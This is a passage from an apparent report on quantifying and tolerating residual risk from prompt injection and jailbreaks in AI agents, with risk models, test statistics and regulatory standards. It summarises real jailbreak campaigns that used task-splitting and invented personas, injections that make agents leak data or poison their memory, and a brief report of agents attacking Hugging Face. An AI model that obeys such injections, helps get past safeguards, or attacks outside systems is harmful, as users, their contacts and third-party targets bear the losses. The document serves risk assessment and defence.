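For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. This happens to match the share in the invented fleet, but many of these injections were not attacks. Some were instructions to protect a site's content or to detect bots. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata, so an agent's exposure depends partly on how its software turns a page into text. The researchers also ran 5,200 experiments on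 13 models, which rarely obeyed the injections. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text.

Attackers put injections where the agents they want to hijack will read them, rather than at random across the web. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its platform containing hidden instructions for the AI systems it uses to detect malicious code. An agent that inspects suspicious files may therefore meet far more than one injection in 100,000 documents. Web archives also contain no private mail, so the searches by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues can't show how often a mail assistant meets an attack.

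The main public evidence on jailbreaks is developers' reports about users they have caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of banned accounts doesn't show how many people tried to misuse the model, because one person may hold several accounts and others may have escaped detection. If Anthropic improved its detection, the number would rise even if misuse stayed the same.

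Exposure also depends on the other factors. Google expects attacks on agents to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of the work. If attackers weigh effort against reward, halving the success rate may reduce the yearly harm by more than half, since some will give up. For the same reason, a company that connects its mail assistants to a payment system should expect more attacks as well as larger losses.

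### Attacks and losses so far

The best-documented attack through a jailbroken agent is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attackers' methods, the operators split the attacks into separate tasks and used invented personas to get past the safeguards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then looked for vulnerabilities, exploited them, collected passwords and extracted data.

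Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that the group attacked roughly thirty organisations and "succeeded in a small number of cases". The jailbreak worked well enough for the attackers to run a whole campaign, yet most of the attempted intrusions failed, presumably because of the targets' defences or the agent's mistakes. A jailbreak success rate close to 100% would therefore have greatly overstated the share of targets breached.

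Other reports describe criminals who used the same tool for money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) covers a large-scale extortion operation that relied on Claude Code, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the fullest account for 2026 and covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) adds that the people behind such attacks often supervised the AI rather than working hands-on. These cases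 are good evidence that such attacks happen, but a poor basis for estimating how often, because they all come from one developer's account of attackers it caught.

Most of the well-known prompt injection cases are demonstrations, including the data thefts from the 17 products on Willison's list and from the GitHub connector. The table separates demonstrations from attacks on real targets.

| Case | Date | What happened | Kind of evidence |
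|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code | Reported August 2025 | Criminals used a coding agent to extort victims on a large scale | Real attack |
| Espionage with Claude Code | September 2025 | Attackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few | Real attack |
| Russian-aligned espionage | December 2025 to August 2026 | Attackers targeted more than 20 organisations | Real attack |
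| Web pages with commands to delete files | Reported April 2026 | Site owners planted crude injections | Attempt that Google thought unlikely to work |
| Data theft from 17 products | By June 2025 | Researchers showed that injections could make the products leak data | Demonstration |
| Resignation email from the Atlas browser agent | 2025 | OpenAI's automated attacker made the agent send it | Demonstration |

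A Sophos author writing in SC Media similarly describes the threat from prompt injection as still mostly theoretical, and says no high-profile disaster on the scale of a large company had yet happened. Sophos sells security products and would gain from a more alarming account, so the concession is fairly credible.

But the lack of reported disasters doesn't show that losses are small. Developers can search their logs for users who misuse a model, whereas the victim of an injection may never learn that her agent forwarded her invoices. A company might trace a $2,000 theft to a false invoice without discovering that an injection caused it. The hypothetical fleet could have 180 such thefts a year without any reaching the news.

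The loss from a typical hijack is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues cite 859,532 complaints of internet crime to the FBI in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint on average. If each hijack cost that much, the hypothetical fleet would lose $3.5 million a year instead of $365,000. But the complaints cover all kinds of internet crime, and people may be less likely to report small losses, so the average is only a rough guide.

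An injection can also cause losses long after the agent reads it. The SC Media article warns that some agents keep notes between sessions, and that a poisoned note acts as a back door every time the agent starts. A company that counts only the first stolen document would underestimate the loss per successful attack.

There is little public data on the share of successful attacks that someone stops before they do harm. For misuse of a developer's model, Anterola and colleagues say that an auditor would need to know how often users evade monitoring, how often identity checks accept the wrong people, and how often attackers take over approved accounts. Only the developer holds those figures. In published misuse reports, a "disrupted" operation may be one that the developer stopped early or one that had already robbed its victims, and the two cases would affect the estimate very differently.

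### What a clean test shows

A company can measure the second factor itself by attacking its own agents. If each attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no successes can reject any *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 1,000 failed attacks the bound is 0.3%, as in FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks. For the invented fleet, that rate would still mean 55 hijacks a year. To show that the fleet should expect less than one hijack a year, the company would need about 55,000 attacks without a success. The 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with all safeguards on give a bound of only 2.3%.

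Small tests are just as imprecise when some attacks succeed. If the fleet's 1% rate came from 10 successes in 1,000 attacks, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.5% to 1.8%, or 90 to 330 hijacks a year. Anterola and colleagues discuss a test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. The 95% interval for that success rate is roughly 3% to 56%.

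The 3/n bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and it assumes that the result of each attack is independent. Suppose the 1,000 attacks were 50 rewordings each of 20 techniques, and that rewording never changed the outcome. The test would then contain only 20 independent results, and the bound would be about 14% of techniques instead of 0.3% of attacks.

An automated attacker's attempts may not be independent. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an attacker that adds random tokens to an injection, keeps those that make success more likely and repeats the process. Each attempt builds on the one before, so the tester can't use the number of attempts in the formula. The tester can count whole searches instead, because those are independent. If 30 searches fail, the formula gives an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that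 another search of the same length succeeds.

Testers of other safety-critical software have met the same limit. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing can't establish reliability this high, even when combined with the other evidence then available, such as good development practices.

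They also gave a simple way to turn a clean test into a prediction. If a tester knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a chance of about t/(t + s) of running for another *s* hours without failing, or about 50% for another *t* hours. Applying the same formula to attacks, the invented fleet would have about a 5% chance (1,000/19,250) of getting through a year of 18,250 attacks without a hijack after 1,000 failed attacks in testing. A company could justify a higher figure only if it had other good evidence of security.

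Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with failures in ordinary operation, so their limits are optimistic for agents under attack.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so a prompt that the model usually refuses may still work once in 10,000 runs. A test that records only success or failure doesn't measure this probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for every prompt in a test, then extrapolates from the highest values to predict how likely the most effective prompt in a much larger set would be to work.

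The forecast works like this:

1. Estimate each test prompt's probability of success, *p*.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a line relating the logarithm of −ln *p* to the logarithm of the number of prompts.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts that the model will meet in use.

In an invented example, the best of 100 prompts works once in a million runs, and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. If *p* is the best prompt's chance of working on a single run, −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best of 10,000 would work about once in 460 runs, and the best of 100,000 about once in 60.

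| Number of prompts | How often the best one works |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 run in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 run in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 run in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 run in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 run in 15 |

The tester may not have seen a single harmful answer, but should still expect some once the model is in wide use.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using up to 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close, though some missed by much more. The method underestimated the danger about a third of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to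 all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones, underestimated it 72% of the time.

They also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single prompt worked often. Blocking the most dangerous prompts would not remove this risk, because it comes from many prompts that each work very rarely.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is still useful, because a company can use it to judge whether to expect roughly one failure a year or a thousand. However, the researchers did not let attackers adapt, and they assumed that prompts in use would resemble those in the test. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of prompts tested, while popular models answer billions of requests. They suggest updating the forecast after launch, so that a developer could watch for rising probabilities before the first serious failure.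 This would help most against attacks that change gradually.

### Why identical agents fail together

If each attack's outcome were independent of the others, most years would bring between 155 and 210 hijacks, close to the estimate of 180. But all 100,000 assistants run the same model with the same instructions, so an injection that works on one will probably work on many.

Suppose someone finds a new technique that succeeds 60% of the time, and attackers use it 10,000 times in two days before the company blocks it. In an ordinary two days, the fleet faces 100 attacks and suffers one hijack. This time it suffers 6,000 hijacks and loses $12 million, as much as it would normally lose in 33 years.

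If the company expects such an event once every ten years, its expected yearly loss rises from $365,000 to about $1.6 million. It would lose about $365,000 in most years and more than $12 million in a year with such an event. After several years without one, its accountants might reasonably conclude that the lower figure was correct. The average is useful for comparing costs over a long period, but a company that sets aside $1.6 million could not pay for a year with a major loss.

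Averages can also give the wrong expected loss when several factors rise together. A company that tested its agents on random days would nearly always measure a success rate of about 1%, because the new technique works for only two days in ten years. The fleet would face an average of 19,250 attacks a year over those ten years. Multiplying these figures gives about 200 hijacks a year, but the true average is about 780 because the extra attacks arrive when the success rate is high. The company should therefore estimate ordinary years and outbreaks separately and add the results, weighting each outbreak by its probability.

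Even a slight tendency to fail together makes a large difference. If *n* attacks each succeed with probability *p*, and the outcomes of any two attacks have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of successes is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With 18,250 attacks and a 1% success rate, the standard deviation of the number of successful attacks is about 13 if the outcomes are uncorrelated. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.01, it is about 180, which is roughly the average number of successes. A test of a few dozen attacks would almost certainly fail to detect a correlation this small.

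Real attackers reuse techniques. Khodayari and colleagues found that a small number of templates accounted for most of the injections on the web. The templates in circulation mostly fail, so this reuse alone doesn't predict an outbreak, but it suggests that a template that worked would spread quickly.

One advantage of identical agents is that a single fix protects all of them. If the company blocked the new technique after six hours instead of two days, and the attacks arrived at a steady rate, there would be 750 hijacks and the company would lose $1.5 million. Faster detection would therefore be worth far more than using better training to halve the ordinary success rate to 0.5%, which would save about $180,000 a year and might leave the new technique just as effective as before.

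Limits on permissions help in both situations. If a cap on payments reduced the loss per hijack from $2,000 to $200, an ordinary year would cost $36,500 and the outbreak $1.2 million.

The company could also run half of the assistants on a different model. If a technique worked on only one of the two models, an outbreak would cause about 3,000 hijacks instead of 6,000. But outbreaks could occur on either model, so there would be about twice as many, and the expected loss would stay the same. The split would usually halve the loss in the worst year, though this benefit would shrink if the same technique worked on both models, as some attacks do.

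### Published estimates of misuse risk

Researchers have begun to estimate the expected yearly damage from cyberattacks that use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of such attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

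The researchers first estimated the damage without AI from past incidents and expert reviews. For one of their nine risk models, which describes a ransomware attack on a small company, they then asked nine security experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve particular hacking problems. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers and estimated again. Because this took a lot of the experts' time, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and used its estimates across all nine models. Finally, they used a computer to draw thousands of random values from the ranges and produce a distribution of yearly losses.

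In seven of the nine models, risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. It was lower in the other two, which the researchers attribute partly to how Claude estimated its ranges. No single quantity explained most of the increase across the models.

The size of the increase is much less certain. On the ransomware model, estimates from the human experts and the simulated ones sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Their probabilities agreed well, but Claude's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. The human experts also disagreed with one another, and one gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI figure it was supposed to adjust. The average loss in the human estimates was so far above the middle half of the distribution that a few extreme values must have dominated the average. Murray and colleagues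 advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now.

They also estimated risk before safeguards, assuming that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous abilities through a jailbreak or an open-weight model. To estimate residual risk for a closed model, someone would still have to multiply their figures by the share of attackers who get past the safeguards and stay undetected long enough to do damage.

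Anterola and colleagues include that step. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their model then adjusts the harm for how a developer releases its AI, such as to the public or only to approved customers. They calculate that a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year.

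This implies about $67 billion of extra harm a year from public release. The result scales with the cost of cybercrime, and uncertainty in that cost alone gives a range of $13 billion to $133 billion. The researchers chose the other inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative, so the $67 billion is closer to a worked example than a forecast, and the 1.5% is not evidence that any existing safeguards cut access that far. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to give a figure.

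These models depend on expert opinion because there are few past cases to count. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates. The methods are comparable, but nuclear engineers study plants whose designs change slowly, while the experts in the cyber study had to guess the effects of AI abilities that did not yet exist.

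A company that estimates its own losses has a similar problem. Suppose it knows each of the four factors to within a factor of three either way, with 95% confidence, and the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The errors partly cancel, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√4, or nine, either way. The invented fleet's expected loss would be between about $40,000 and $3.3 million a year, not counting the risk of an outbreak.

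*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) offers a rule for deciding when such an estimate is too uncertain to publish. It ranks direct measurements first, then estimates from related data, then expert opinion. If the experts' plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, it recommends giving no estimate. The fleet's range covers a factor of 81, so it would be just narrow enough to publish, but it is based on a threefold error, which is optimistic for factors that almost nobody has measured.

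Many decisions don't require an estimate of the total loss. A company deciding whether to make users approve outgoing mail can compare the same fleet's losses with and without approval, since the number of attacks affects both equally. If tests show that users catch four out of five malicious drafts, approval removes about 80% of the loss from such drafts, whether the fleet faces 2,000 attacks a year or 200,000. The company needs the number of attacks only to work out whether that saving is worth the users' time.

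## What makes a residual risk acceptable

Deciding whether to deploy an agent requires judging how much harm is tolerable, who may have to bear it, and what benefit would justify it, even if the agent's expected losses could be estimated perfectly. Regulators of factories, power stations and aircraft have made such judgments for decades, often stating their limits as numbers, but AI developers and lawmakers mostly haven't.

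### Four standards that can disagree

People who call an agent "safe enough" may have any of four standards in mind.

A **risk threshold** limits the estimated risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

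A **capability threshold** is a level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The ability to build working exploits without human help could be one.

A **safeguard test** requires the defences to reach a set level, regardless of what the model can do. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is an example.

A **baseline comparison** measures how much risk the system adds to the risk already present. One example is capability gain, which is used in the jailbreak severity scales.

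These standards can overlap. The example from Koessler and colleagues is a risk threshold, but it limits an increase, so it also needs a baseline. The standards can also give conflicting answers about the same product. The invented fleet of 100,000 mail assistants, in which 1% of injections succeed, is an example. It loses $365,000 in an ordinary year, but averages about $1.6 million in losses a year when rare outbreaks are included. The rules below are also invented.

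| Standard | Rule | Result for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Expected losses stay below $500,000 a year | Passes if the estimate leaves out outbreaks, fails if it includes them |
| Capability threshold | A model that can build exploits unaided needs extra safeguards | Needs none, if the model can't build exploits |
| Safeguard test | No more than 1 in 1,000 test injections succeeds | Fails |
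| Baseline comparison | Losses don't exceed the $2 million a year that fraudsters took when staff handled the mail | Passes |

The company could truthfully advertise that its assistants are safer than the staff they replaced, even if the assistants were inadequate for a customer who wanted strong defences.

### Why developers rely on capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk is what people want to limit. But nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model exceeds a risk threshold. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a practice network by letting it try. The chance that criminals will use the model to cause $500 million of damage next year is harder to estimate, because it depends on who the criminals are, what else they could use and how well their victims defend themselves.

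Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first define how much risk would be too much. The company should then use that limit to help choose its capability thresholds, by asking which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. When it decides whether to release a model, it should rely mainly on those thresholds and treat risk estimates as a secondary input. The estimates could play a more direct part if they become more reliable.

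The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives similar reasons for caution in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025): the lack of historical data, the possibility of unprecedented failures, and the difficulty of modelling how people and AI systems interact.

Many companies appear to have skipped the first step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers most often use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. Such a threshold shows that a harm is possible, but it often leaves out circumstances that affect the risk, such as which attackers are active. Because the safeguards aren't tied to a particular harm of a particular size, it's hard to work out how strong they need to be.

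A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold must add safeguards, but the threshold doesn't specify how well those safeguards must resist jailbreaks. Under the same threshold, one company's safeguards could take ten minutes to break and another's seven hours, and both companies could claim to have met their obligation. Developers therefore need a second standard for how much risk can remain once safeguards are in place.

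Baseline comparisons have a different weakness, which is that small increases in risk can accumulate when the baseline moves. Ziosi and colleagues list developers' baselines, which include human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the risk of the one before, the risk after ten releases can reach 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original, even though every release passed. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect. A fixed baseline prevents it, and so does the principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

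### The British bands

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It gives the boundaries as a person's yearly risk of death.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
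| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | The operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator usually asks for nothing more |

HSE calls these figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the actual risk for construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most decisions therefore depend on whether a risk in the middle band has been reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

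The phrase gets its meaning from a court case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. As HSE recounts, the Court of Appeal held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. The greater the risk, the less weight the owner could give to cost. In practice, an operator has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, mentions a suggestion that operators near the upper limit should spend up to ten times what a measure is worth.

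The same reasoning can guide the choice of safeguards for the mail assistants. Suppose users who approve every outgoing message catch four in five malicious drafts, which saves $292,000 of the $365,000 lost in an ordinary year. If each assistant sends five messages a day, each approval takes ten seconds, and an hour of a user's time costs $40, approvals cost about $20 million a year. That is almost 70 times the benefit, so even a demanding regulator wouldn't insist on them. But suppose the stolen data always goes to addresses the user has never written to, and each user sends only 12 messages a year to new addresses. Approving only those messages would cost about $133,000 a year and save the same $292,000. ALARP would require the company to introduce these approvals, even if its losses were already below some threshold.

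Averages can hide a danger to many people at once, so HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. At that frequency, an accident that kills exactly 50 people causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. At the time, HSE valued preventing a death at £1 million, so a plain cost-benefit calculation would justify spending only £10,000 a year to prevent the accident. Society evidently minds one disaster more than the same number of scattered deaths. A company with 100,000 identical agents could likewise set one limit for average losses and another for the chance that many agents are jailbroken at once.

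The British numbers don't apply to agents because they are limits on the risk of death. Each user of the invented fleet has about a 1 in 550 chance of a hijack per year, which is worse than the limit for workers, but a typical hijack costs $2,000. The limits differ even among industries that can kill people. The HSE document that first set them out did so for nuclear power, and a later edition, available from ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that some hazards are more readily acceptable than others.

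### One in a billion flight hours

The aviation target is much stricter. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that engineers can derive this figure from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million hours. They assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident, and dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ for each condition.

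A deployer could divide a risk budget in the same way. If a company could tolerate one ruinous payment per century, and its agent had ten routes to making one, each route could lead to such a payment no more than once in a thousand years. But the calculation works only if the list of routes is complete, and attackers look for routes that nobody has listed.

Attackers also make a model's failure rate unstable. Suppose the safeguards fail on one in a billion prompts. A user who sent 100 random prompts a day would expect to wait about 27,000 years for a failure. An attacker with software and many accounts could send a million a day and expect to find one in under three years, or much sooner if the search improves along the way. Unlike a crack in a turbine blade, a prompt that works can be reused and shared, and the failure rate for anyone who has it may be close to 100%.

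Aircraft designers can multiply the failure rates of independent backup systems to estimate how often all of them will fail together. Layers of safeguards against jailbreaks often share weaknesses, so the same calculation can underestimate how often an attack will get past all of them.

The analogy is still somewhat useful for untargeted attacks. Burglars also choose their victims, but insurers can price burglary because many burglars act separately and the total number of burglaries changes slowly. Similarly, if thousands of unrelated people plant crude injections on web pages, the injections may succeed against an agent at a fairly steady rate. That rate poorly predicts what one skilled group could do, or what happens after a new technique spreads.

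Another aviation practice is more useful for agents. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells designers to assume that any single component may fail, however unlikely that is, and to make sure the aircraft can still land. Designers don't need a failure rate to do this. For a mail assistant, the equivalent is to assume that an injection has hijacked the model and check that the surrounding software still prevents an intolerable loss.

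### What laws and developers require

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk until the remaining risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, is "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they choose themselves beforehand. A tool that scores CVs for recruiters would normally count as high-risk, but a general mail assistant probably wouldn't. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Article 9 requirements to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

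The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary and covers the most capable general models. Developers who sign it commit to defining risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and to explaining how they will decide whether each risk is acceptable. They must also include a safety margin to account for the limits of their tests and for safeguards that may work less well than expected. The Code doesn't set the size of this margin. If red teams needed 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, one developer could assume that real attackers would need only ten hours, while another could assume 30.

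In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the order encourages but doesn't require developers to give the government and trusted partners early access to models. The government could have access up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, so a model doesn't have to stay below any failure rate to be released.

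Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline. A government can therefore decide that a jailbreak is intolerable without having published a standard for which jailbreaks are tolerable. Officials and Anthropic had not agreed beforehand how large a capability gain would justify a suspension, so they disagreed about what the evidence had to show as well as about the evidence itself.

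Developers' own frameworks are hardly more exact. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with high capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires an internal body to approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Anthropic's 2025 policy asked for safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy marked the most risk the company would accept under its existing safeguards, but Anthropic admitted it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold.

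None of these texts includes a maximum success rate for jailbreaks or a minimum cost of finding one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for how it set its risk tolerance, because terms such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" left the decision to the company. It recommended that the developer state the most risk it would accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity.

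Companies are also changing their frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company can revise its own limit when it becomes inconvenient, which is one reason for someone outside the company to set it.

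### Consent and harm to outsiders

HSE's risk limit for members of the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. The public limit applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". This distinction matters for agents because an agent can often hurt people other than the person who chose to use it.

A user's consent is a good reason to let her risk her own money, but not other people's secrets. Someone who connects an assistant to her mailbox may know that a prompt injection could expose her emails, and accept this because the assistant saves her an hour a day. But the mailbox also holds emails from her doctor, clients and sister, who save no time and were never asked to accept the risk. If the hijacked assistant then sends malicious emails to her contacts, the harm reaches people who may not use AI at all.

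The user's consent does not make jailbreak risk acceptable, because the user is the attacker. When a fraudster uses a jailbroken model to message pensioners, the pensioners have had no say in how strong the model's safeguards should be. The developer earns money from the fraudster's subscription, and other customers benefit from a model that refuses fewer harmless requests.

An employer has a similar conflict of interest, even when it means well. Suppose each of the fleet's roughly 182 yearly hijacks costs the company $2,000 and outsiders another $3,000. A safeguard that costs $600,000 a year and prevents 80% of hijacks would save the company only $292,000, so the company would reject it on financial grounds. Including outsiders' losses, the safeguard would save about $730,000. Because that exceeds its cost, a regulator would require it under ALARP without having to invoke gross disproportion.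 If a court made the company pay for outsiders' losses, the company would have a reason to buy the safeguard voluntarily.

In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, which is below the line for a broadly acceptable risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were saving money by skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants at risk. A low average risk doesn't excuse a provider for leaving out a cheap safeguard when other people would suffer the harm.

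Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds, but they want companies to define their own in the meantime. The Frontier Model Forum favours a discussion among stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle, a group that more obviously includes developers and deployers than members of the public. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to consult the public directly or through panels.

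HSE's limit for large accidents came from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames and the political decision that followed. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE then used that decision as a reference point for other sites. A government could do the same with agents by publishing its reasons for allowing or refusing one difficult deployment, such as an agent that pays benefits, and applying the same reasoning to later cases.

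Regulators also have disadvantages. Developers hold most of the data on attempted misuse, and a limit that takes two years to agree on may refer to attacks that nobody uses any more. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting the level of harm it will tolerate and requiring developers to show, with evidence outsiders can check, how their current safeguards keep harm within that level.

### Whether the limit should be a number

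Setting a numerical threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to relax it after seeing the results. If managers have agreed to launch only when fewer than 1 in 1,000 test attacks succeed, they can't easily call 1 in 100 acceptable a week before launch. Numbers also let a company compare its options. It may find that it's spending millions to reduce a small risk of embarrassment while doing little about a larger risk of theft.

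However, a precise limit is of little use when the estimate is very uncertain. The expected loss for the invented fleet could be between about $40,000 and $3.3 million, even without outbreaks. If the limit is $500,000, the fleet passes on its central estimate of $365,000 but fails on the upper end of the range. A rule therefore has to specify which figure counts. If it uses the upper end, uncertainty counts against the company, which gives it a reason to collect better data. With an estimate accurate to within a factor of two, the upper end would fall to $730,000, and the company would have to reduce its expected loss by about a third to pass.

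HSE similarly demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially for harm that is irreversible or could affect future generations. It also expects operators to follow established good practice regardless of their risk estimates. This protects against a company using an optimistic estimate to justify leaving out a safeguard that its competitors consider basic.

Numerical limits can also distort risk estimates. A developer that may release a model only if its estimated risk is below 1% has a strong incentive to choose assumptions that give 0.9%. Safety engineers have complained about even the long-established British limits, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues do in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. In August 2025, Schuett, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was still unclear which specific thresholds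 would suit advanced AI.

A limit on jailbreak success is easier to check than a limit on yearly harm, because testers can measure the success rate directly. But a rule that "no more than 1% of attacks may succeed" would have to specify the test conditions, or a developer could pass by choosing weak attacks. Even then, the rule would test the agent's safeguards and not measure its risk, which also depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. An agent that can make payments should therefore have to meet a stricter limit than one that only summarises the news.

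A numerical risk threshold is easiest to justify for frequent, moderate losses such as false invoices, because a company can check its estimate against actual losses each year and correct it. Nobody can do this for a rare catastrophe such as a biological attack, so a threshold of, for example, one in a million a year would suggest knowledge that nobody has. A developer can still state how much harm it would refuse to risk and explain why it believes its safeguards are sufficient, without claiming to know the probability to the nearest power of ten.

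## Rules for granting tools and autonomy

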